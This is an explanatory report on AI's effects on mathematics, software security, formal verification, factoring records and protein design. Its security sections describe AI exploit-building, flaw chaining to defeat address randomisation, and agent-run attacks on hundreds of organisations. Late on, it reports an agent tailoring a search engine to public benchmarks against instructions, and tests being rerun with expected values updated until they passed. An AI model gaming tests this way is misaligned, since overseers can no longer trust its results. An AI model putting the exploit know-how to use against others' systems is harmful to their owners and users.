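Other results did take a lot of effort. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company spent millions of dollars on computation. Persistence within an attempt can matter too. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* credits the proof of the "cycle double cover" conjecture, which is about networks, partly to a prompt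 that told GPT-5.6 Sol not to give up.

The computation behind the unit distance, Riemann and Poincaré results does not appear to be public. The Riemann proof combined human and AI work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The last stage did rely on tireless machine work, because the proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

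### Abundant proofs and scarce readers

The Riemann proof passed several independent checks within about a day, but nobody can read it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a human-readable version and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Tao had described this possibility in August. He argues that proofs in mathematics are becoming abundant, while the field's journals, prizes and careers are still designed for a time when they were scarce. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, persuading other mathematicians to absorb and use it, and finally working it into the textbooks. When proofs were hard to find, the other stages mostly kept up. If AI makes proofs easy to find, unfinished work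 piles up at each later stage.

Lean can do much of the checking, but Tao expects the acceptance of proofs to remain a slow, human process. He also thinks AI can make a proof so smooth that it hides the difficult parts, which readers of a human-written proof can spot from the author's awkward remarks and unusually careful steps. Even if a computer had verified a proof, he would not publish the result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

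The backlog is already visible on Bloom's website. People have submitted dozens of AI-written proofs there, and for many of them no expert has yet offered to check and vouch for the work. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read or ever will read. In October the preprint server arXiv began to limit how many papers each person can submit.

Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for checking and explaining proofs and less for finding them first. Weinreich doubts this will work, because checking a flood of AI papers "sounds boring" and companies will soon offer to automate that too. In July, Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, and Tao then published an explanation of the counterexample. Weinreich points out that Tao, by his own account, was reporting ideas he had obtained from AI. He also argues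 that people come to understand mathematics by writing it themselves, so reading a machine's proofs is no substitute. He wants mathematicians to reject AI entirely, and helped set up the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by late September.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also wants to keep human understanding central, but he has little sympathy for the association's complaint that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". He expects that people who understood the ideas in all 372 October results could do many new things with them. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that human understanding is the real product of mathematics and proofs were always a by-product, and that people who mourn the loss of theorem-proving are therefore mourning the wrong thing.

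Some of this disagreement reflects people's different reasons for doing mathematics. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them because he sees no point now that AI can. Wouter van Doorn, who does mathematics in his spare time, still works on them. He compares it to playing the piano, which people enjoy even though a machine could play better.

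### Are the good problems running out?

Tao also worries that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", in a remark Willison quoted in September. A good problem can occupy researchers for decades and lead them to new methods. If an AI solves it in an afternoon with a proof that nobody studies, mathematicians get the answer but may lose much of what the search would have produced.

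There is no general shortage of unsolved problems yet. Nine-tenths of OpenAI's 4,000 problems and 63 of Bloom's 68 favourites were still unsolved after those sweeps. Solutions can also lead to new work. Within weeks of the unit distance result, people had improved on it, and Bloom and three colleagues had used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture. But AI has so far been much better at solving problems than at posing them. Yang-Hui He, who helped devise a test for AI-made conjectures, finds that no major one has yet passed it. The test requires that an AI come up with the conjecture without human steering, and that the conjecture be clear and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on.

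The supply could also shrink if people stop sharing ideas. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. Tao fears that researchers will now keep their promising ideas to themselves, since even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. Bloom's list exists because Erdős shared his problems with anyone who would listen.

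## Evidence from software security

Much of the software behind the internet is open source, so anyone can read the code and look for mistakes, but security flaws can still survive there for decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this to how few people had the skill to find them. Those people don't have time to read all the code, and many maintainers are volunteers. Reviewers also skip files because they assume somebody has already checked them.

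For years, automated tools called fuzzers have searched code for faults by feeding programs millions of random inputs and checking for crashes. Fuzzers are cheap and can run continuously, but they don't understand the code they test. FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, yet automated tools had run one faulty line five million times without exposing the fault. Claude Mythos Preview found the 16-year-old fault in early 2026.

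### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for vulnerabilities. They first asked it to rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely the file was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants might get a 1, and one that handles raw data from the internet a 5. Starting with the highest-rated files, they assigned each file its own agent to look for a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to test the guess. Giving the agents different files made it less likely that hundreds of them would find the same flaw. A final agent read each report and threw out the trivial ones.

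The researchers looked mainly for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, partly because a standard tool can detect these errors while the program runs and so filter out false reports. All 112 flaws that the team had reported in the Firefox browser with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned out to be real. Logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong people, have no equally reliable detector.

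A thousand AI runs searching for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen. The most serious was 27 years old and would have let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

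The cost per success depends on what counts as a success. Each attempt cost about $20. If only the 27-year-old flaw counts, the success rate p was 1 in 1,000 and the success cost about $20,000, which is 400 times the cost of the run that found it. If every finding counts and there were 40 of them, each cost about $500.

Both figures leave out people's time. Suppose an expert paid $120 an hour needs eight hours to check the result of one run. If the expert checks only the 40 results that the crash detector confirmed, the total is $1,460 per flaw. Without the detector, the expert would have to check all thousand runs, and the total would be $24,500 per flaw.

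### Friction and hard barriers

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to turn it into an "exploit", a working method of attack. Operating systems have layers of defences to prevent this. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that rely mainly on friction, rather than on hard barriers, to become much weaker, because a model gets through tedious steps quickly. Their examples of hard barriers include address randomisation, which puts the kernel, the core of the operating system, at an unpredictable place in memory.

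Their results on Linux only partly support the distinction. Mythos Preview found serious memory errors in the Linux kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. Yet several thousand scans produced no working remote attack, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the layered defences. On FreeBSD, another operating system, the model built a working remote attack within hours from a 17-year-old flaw in code that the usual protections happened not to cover. The contrast suggests that the Linux defences did help to stop remote attacks, although thousands of failures by one model don't prove that a better one would fail too.

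The defences were less effective against an attacker who already had an ordinary account on a Linux machine and wanted full control of it. In nearly a dozen cases, the model gained full control by combining two, three or four flaws. Address randomisation did not stop it, because it could use one flaw to find the memory address it needed to exploit another.

Address randomisation is therefore a hard barrier only for an attacker who has a single flaw, and that attacker can search separately for the second flaw needed to get past it. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of finding each kind of flaw. Finding one kind takes 100 runs on average, and finding both takes about 150, because the attacker keeps the first while looking for the second. Even four kinds would take only about 210 runs. If both flaws had to turn up in the same run, the average would be 10,000.

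A defence stays hard to break if an attacker can't split the problem into parts and solve them one at a time. A long encryption key has this property, since a nearly correct guess helps the attacker no more than any other wrong guess. But the software that uses the key may have flaws. Mythos Preview found mistakes in widely used cryptography libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted messages without breaking the underlying mathematics.

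### Ability or thoroughness?

Combining flaws also takes skill, and the best evidence that Mythos Preview had more of it comes from comparisons with earlier models. Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. At its success rate, Opus 4.6 would have needed tens of thousands of attempts to match that.

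The difference was smaller for finding flaws. Anthropic ran several models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step severity scale. Opus 4.6 and a related model each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two mildest steps, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which neither of the others did. But it costs several times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so the older model might have found as many mild crashes for the same money.

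In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that much cheaper models can do a large part of the work. Fort's company, AISLE, has built a rival system that can use models from any developer. AISLE isolated the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had published and showed it to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and another called that code secure.

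AISLE had given the models a lot of help by choosing the right piece of code and often adding hints. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, another security company, reports that when it gave several models the whole file, as Anthropic had, none found the flaw. They came closer when given only the faulty function, but they found the flaw reliably only with a precise description of how it worked.

False alarms are a bigger problem. After a reader's challenge, AISLE tested six of the models on a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one correctly classified the code as safe every time, and three got it wrong every time. If a program has 10,000 functions and one is flawed, a model that flags every function raises 9,999 false alarms. Fort argues that "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere" would find more flaws than one brilliant detective, but he accepts that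 a useful system has to filter out the false alarms.

AISLE's record on real software is stronger evidence. Its system found all 12 of the flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and it was working before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort cites a University of California, Berkeley ranking that puts the company first in three of eight categories. However, AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record shows the value of a well-organised search more than that of small models.

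Other critics compared Mythos Preview with its closest competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found that the two performed similarly. The security writer Bruce Schneier publicised that result in May and added that GPT-5.5 was generally available, while Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) said it was "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. It also called Anthropic's data "fishy" and criticised the company for withholding details.

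Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains part of the disagreement. Some of the tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. On a combined index of security benchmarks, the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits.

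Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws published by 21 major organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had just promised its partners and other participants up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. The curl project is a useful test because other AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly. Mythos Preview reported five flaws there, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

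Schneier's argument is therefore reasonable for finding flaws, but not for exploiting them. Much of the rise in discoveries probably came from thoroughly searching code that nobody had examined with such tools before. Greater ability still helps this search indirectly. Epoch AI notes that a model that can build an exploit can show that a flaw is real, so people waste less time on false alarms. This lowers v in the formula.

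### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

When Anthropic published the study in April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws the model had found. Anthropic was having outside experts check its most serious findings before reporting them, and the model was soon finding flaws far faster than the experts could check them. By May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), progress was limited by how fast people could verify, report and repair flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers, already busy with large numbers of poor AI-written reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

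Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of its findings in open-source software. Openwall (2026) recorded the May figures for reports and repairs.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws already reported. Some of those will never need fixing because they are false alarms or are in code attackers can't normally reach. Outside firms have reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 94% of them real.

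The number of repairs is in dispute. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 fixed flaws, while its more detailed ledger showed 202 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Garrity's count had reached only 217. Anthropic says that some maintainers release fixes without announcing them, which makes counting difficult. By any of these counts, maintainers have fixed less than 2% of the possible flaws.

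Garrity also found that the model overrates the severity of flaws. It rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. In April, contractors working for Anthropic had agreed exactly with the model's rating on 89% of 198 reports. The maintainers' ratings are probably more reliable, because they know how people use their software.

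Organisations with paid staff have done much better with their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations could fix the flaws themselves, without sending a report to an outside volunteer and waiting for it to be read.

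The difference makes sense given the costs. Suppose a flaw costs $500 to find and takes an engineer two days to fix. At $120 an hour, the repair costs $1,920, so making the search free would cut the total by only about a fifth. AI can draft repairs too, but someone who knows the software usually has to check that they don't break anything.

Users then have to install the patch. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, summarised by Tenable (2026), found that the median time organisations took to install a patch had risen from 32 days to 43.

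### From disclosure to attack

Attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw it fixed. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws and asked it to choose those it might be able to exploit. It chose 40 and built working exploits for more than half of them. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Such work had previously taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

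Attackers have become somewhat faster in practice. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 495 flaws that VulnCheck first recorded as exploited in the first half of the year. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication stayed roughly the same, at about 200, even though the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. The share that attackers were already using by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

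Garrity identified 1,061 flaws found by AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity concludes that giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers, and that the dangers have so far been "overhyped relative to the evidence".

Those figures end in June, and later ones are less reassuring. Google found that monthly disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. Google attributes the increase more to attackers quickly exploiting known flaws than to a large number of secret ones. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovered would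 let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine.

A few recent attacks have also been fast enough to threaten anyone who takes 43 days to install a patch. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), written for the investment firm a16z, describes an operation that began on 31 August. One person used a few hundred agents to attack print-management software through two flaws disclosed four days earlier. Starting from an empty workspace, the agents broke into their first target in under four hours, and they eventually broke into 395 organisations in 48 countries. They used a cheap model that anyone can download, so keeping the most capable models away from attackers would not have prevented this.

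Attackers may not need to wait for a patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found an unpatched flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned. Open-source projects often share such information privately while they prepare a fix, which is much riskier if a rumour is enough to find the flaw. In November, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had found a system built to turn patches into attacks automatically.

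### Who gains?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. They point out that fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but are now a standard part of defence. Developers can also search new code before they release it, and users never have to patch the flaws removed at that stage. However, Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could have the advantage during the transition.

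For now, checking is easier for attackers than for defenders. A defender has to confirm that a flaw is real, repair it without breaking anything, and persuade users to install the repair. An attacker can try the exploit on one machine after another, and a successful break-in is enough to prove that it works. A defender also has to protect every machine, because an attacker can profit from any that remain unpatched.

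So far, defenders have probably gained more than attackers where they own the code and have a capable model and staff to act on its findings. Mozilla is the clearest example. The danger has grown for organisations that depend on other people's software and are slow to update it, because attackers need less skill and time to exploit a known flaw. Half of the organisations in the August attack were schools, and few schools are likely to have someone who can test and install a patch within four days.

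## Projects that used to take many person-years

Computer scientists have known for decades how to prove that a program has no flaws of a stated kind, which searching for flaws can't show. They seldom wrote such proofs because the work took so long. Labour was also the main obstacle to many other jobs with a known method, such as translating long mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check and making slow software faster.

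### Proving that a program cannot crash

Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, and having a computer check the proof. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers all of them, usually by showing that every step of the program preserves some fact. Suppose a program reads a file one byte at a time and always checks for the end before moving on. If its position is inside the file before a step, it is still inside after the step, so no file can make the program read past the end.

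A real program needs a huge number of such arguments, each written out in full. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that even experts find the work slow and error-prone. According to Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the expense is why companies rarely use verified code in production.

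In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, and already had small fuzz-test programs. The researchers turned the expected results of these tests into statements for Claude to prove.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A proof checker called Rocq confirmed the proofs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or more than 30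 lines per instruction.

The guarantees hold only when each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that RISC-V is easier to model than x86, the far more common design. The proofs don't apply to x86, although most of the reasoning in them could probably be reused.

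According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and sometimes had to patch a library before proving anything about it. In those cases the proof applies only to the patched code.

### Why many narrow proofs don't make a full verification

Comparing a few weeks for 123 libraries with 20 person-years for the seL4 kernel is misleading, because the seL4 proof covers much more. It shows that the kernel meets its specification. The library proofs establish only the no-crash property, which an image library would satisfy even if it returned a blank picture every time. Each of the 239 proofs also covers only the parts of a library that one test program calls. More proofs of this kind would cover more code, but would never show that the code works correctly.

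Some of the project's other results come closer to full verification. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows the rules of the standard interpreter. The two interpreters gave the same result on 99.95% of 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases.

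In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the programmer Alperen Keles argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name its proven properties. AI has made this more urgent, because the effort of writing a proof used to give some assurance that its author had chosen a property worth proving. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) likewise says that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove.

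Such care matters in practice because partly verified systems can still have bugs. In one experiment, AI agents wrote a new version of zlib in Lean, along with proofs about it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs that found no memory errors in the application code but exposed two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on.

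### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Mathematicians also have many proofs that a computer could check if somebody rewrote them in a language such as Lean. The best comparison of human and AI labour on this work concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort since 2024 to translate a proof into Lean. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents finished a translation in 11 days.

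| | Buzzard's project | Claude's run |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five years planned | 11 days |
| Cost | £1 million grant | About $300,000 for output tokens at list price |
| Proof followed | A modern version | A 1995 account of Wiles's argument |
| Intended result | Reusable theorems for Lean's main library and a guide for readers | A complete checked proof, 13 million lines long |

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* calculated the $300,000 from the six billion output tokens the agents used and the price of a similar public model. That is about $10 for each of the 29,500 theorems in the proof. The total excludes the text the agents reread, the computers that checked their Lean code, staff time and earlier failed attempts. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million. The saving in calendar time is therefore much clearer than the saving in money.

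The agents also relied on earlier human work, including Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that the proof also adapts 106 files from Buzzard's project and another project written by people. During the run, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes told the agents what to work on first.

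The agents could share the work of a long proof even though each theorem depends on earlier ones. Once they had fixed the exact statement of a theorem, one agent could prove it while others were already using it. A statement might turn out to be false, so other agents usually checked each one before work on it began.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of every statement and what it depends on. They then progressed faster than they had forecast. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening.

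Readers still have to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let a tiny false proof of the same theorem pass. Buzzard looked for such a trick in Claude's code and found none, and two independent checkers accepted the proof. The formal statement of the theorem also has to be right. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that Claude's statement matched the one in Mathlib.

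Buzzard points out that the translation adds nothing to mathematicians' understanding of the theorem. It also isn't yet in a form that could be added to the Mathlib library, which already has about 3,000 proposed changes open. Buzzard still plans to deliver the library theorems and readable guide that his grant requires, and he doubts that Anthropic will produce such a guide.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

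RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. Researchers measure that difficulty by trying to factor published challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits, or 250 digits, since February 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026, a date recorded in PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September.

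Lu used Cognition's agent Devin, and Weis used Claude. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Both jobs are tedious. Programmers have to reorganise software written for ordinary processors because a graphics processor performs thousands of similar calculations at once. A program running on idle machines also has to recover from interruptions whenever the owners want their machines back.

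Free programs for the number field sieve, the standard method for factoring numbers of this size, have been available for years, and the agents did not invent a faster one. Stamm-Wilbrandt used one such program to factor a 100-digit challenge number in under eight minutes on a six-core PC. The sieve collects an enormous number of arithmetic relations, then combines them to find the factors. Most of the collecting can be split into independent pieces, so many machines can share it.

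An 862-bit number needs about 2.6 times as much computation as an 829-bit one, and an 896-bit number about 6.7 times as much, according to the usual estimate of the sieve's running time. The processors still had to do all of that work, but a 2.6-fold increase is modest after six years of hardware improvements. The main thing missing was therefore probably somebody willing to do the engineering.

These records didn't change how quickly the work grows with the size of the number, whereas a new algorithm would have. Breaking a 1,024-bit key should take about 30 times as much computation as the 896-bit number did. Weis says many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now do it. A 2,048-bit key, a common size today, should take about 35 billion times as much as the 896-bit number, and better use of idle machines won't make up that difference.

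### Speedups that nobody would pay for

Most software is slower than it could be because speeding it up used to cost more than it saved. Suppose an engineer who costs $1,000 a day needs ten days to cut a program's running costs by 2%. The work pays for itself within a year only if the program costs at least $500,000 a year to run.

The programmer Dan Luu used to make such decisions while working on processors and the Bing search engine. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, he estimates that this kind of work now costs roughly a thousandth as much. The imaginary speedup would then cost $10 and pay for itself on any program that costs $500 a year to run. Adding an hour of checking by someone who earns $120 an hour would raise the threshold to $6,500, still far below the earlier $500,000.

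Luu tried this on ripgrep, a program that searches files for text. Coding agents run it constantly, and on Luu's laptop about one search in a hundred took close to a minute or longer. Luu typed a few sentences asking an agent to make ripgrep translate long searches into machine code while they ran. This made ripgrep about 7% faster on a representative set of such searches. In a separate experiment that took about two minutes to set up, an agent tuned a search engine to Luu's past searches, making it 2% faster than standard ripgrep on later ones. Luu describes these write-ups as quick and not rigorous, so the exact percentages may be wrong. But nobody would have hired an engineer to achieve gains like these on one person's laptop.

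### A compiler for $20,000

Agents can also rebuild large programs from scratch. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new C compiler in about two weeks. A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run, and good free ones already exist for C. The new one was about 100,000 lines long and cost just under $20,000 in tokens. It could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passed about 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

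The compiler was not good enough to replace an existing one. It still needed GCC, the usual free compiler, for one step in starting Linux on x86 machines, and it had no working assembler or linker of its own (the tools that finish a compiled program). The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. By the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

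Extra agents stopped helping for a while when they began compiling the Linux kernel, because all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, so that the agents ran into different bugs.

### When boredom would help

The programmer Edward Yang recommends looking for jobs that people have dismissed as "too much work". In *Bulldozer Method*, Yang gives the example of changing a core function in a language with strict rules about data types. The change may cause errors throughout a large program. The compiler lists them, and an agent can fix them and recompile until none are left.

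Yang warns people to inspect what the agent is doing, because it will keep repeating a dull step when a person "would get bored and look for a better way". In a small example from Luu's records, an agent searching for numbers from 1300 to 9999 wrote out 87 separate alternatives, where a person would probably have written a pattern a few characters long. This did no harm, since both versions run at about the same speed.

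Repetition can also hide mistakes. Yang once asked a model to keep rerunning tests and updating the expected numbers until the tests passed. This saves time if the old numbers are out of date, but if the program is wrong, its wrong answers become the standard for future tests.

A related problem arose in Luu's largest experiment, in which an agent spent a month improving a new text-search engine against a public set of speed tests. The engine became very fast on those tests, but it was more than ten times slower than the best existing engines on tests that Luu had held back. Telling the agent not to tailor its work to the public tests had not prevented this. After Luu told the agent that the engine was doing badly on a second set of tests, the agent improved it enough to match the second tier of existing engines. Luu finds current models poor at designing experiments, so a person still has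 to set up the tests before leaving an agent to work alone for a month.

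## Work that still waits for experiments and people

An AI agent tuning a search engine can test an idea within seconds. A biologist with a new drug candidate may wait weeks for a laboratory result and years for a clinical trial. AI therefore helps most with questions whose answers follow from what people have already written down. If the answer depends on something nobody has measured, somebody still has to take the measurement, even if an AI can suggest which one to take.

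### Answers already in print

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". One group of papers may report that A affects B, and another that B affects C. If nobody reads both, nobody notices that A might affect C.

Swanson's example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten too much in the cold. Papers on the syndrome reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, clumped too easily. Other researchers had found that fish oil thins blood and makes platelets less likely to clump. Swanson found no paper that connected these findings, and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

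Such links are hard to find because there are so many possible combinations. A thousand research specialities form about 500,000 pairs, and a person who spent an hour on each would need about 250 years of full-time work. At a hypothetical ten cents a pair, an AI could go through them all for $50,000.

But the search produces only suggestions. Swanson's reading suggested treating Raynaud's with fish oil, and it took a trial to find out who benefited. The 32-patient trial, published in 1989, found that fish oil delayed attacks in people who had Raynaud's on its own but didn't help people whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

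Kosmos, a system that Edison Scientific released in November 2025, automates much of this kind of search. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and analyses a dataset that the user supplies. Outside scientists checked statements from its reports and judged 79% of them accurate. They judged 82% of the statements taken from the literature accurate, but only 58% of those that combined findings into a new interpretation, which is the step Swanson took. A laboratory that followed up ten of these interpretations could expect to waste about four experiments. Newer models may well do better. A proof checker can reject bad suggestions in mathematics with almost no effort, but checking a suggestion in medicine often requires another experiment.

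### When every attempt needs a laboratory

OpenAI's protein experiments show how the cost of checking ideas limits progress even when generating them is cheap. Drug developers often begin by looking for a small protein that sticks to a particular target in the body. They usually use specialised biology models for this, but *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design such proteins using reasoning and code.

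GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional protein shapes to fit five targets. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. The protein company Onava tested 322 of them in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, though on partly different targets.

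Suppose it costs $5 to design a candidate protein and $200 to make and test it. At OpenAI's success rate, finding one that binds takes about nine tests and costs about $1,890. Better designs would save much more money than cheaper ones. A success rate of 19% would lower the cost to about $1,080, while free designs would lower it only to $1,840.

The targets also varied widely in difficulty. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for the target IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, each success would have cost about $730 for IL-17A and $13,200 for TrkA at these hypothetical prices.

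A second experiment started from antibodies and antibody fragments that earlier laboratory work had found to bind to their targets. OpenAI's models redesigned parts of them, and about two-thirds of the new versions still bound. Starting from molecules known to bind made the success rate high enough that finding a working version takes only one or two tests.

Computer tests could replace some laboratory work if they predicted the results well enough. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a given piece of structure, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But nobody has yet confirmed those results in a laboratory. Binding alone also doesn't make a protein a drug. According to oaoage, researchers still have to test whether the protein binds only to its target, stays stable, has the intended biological effect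 and is safe.

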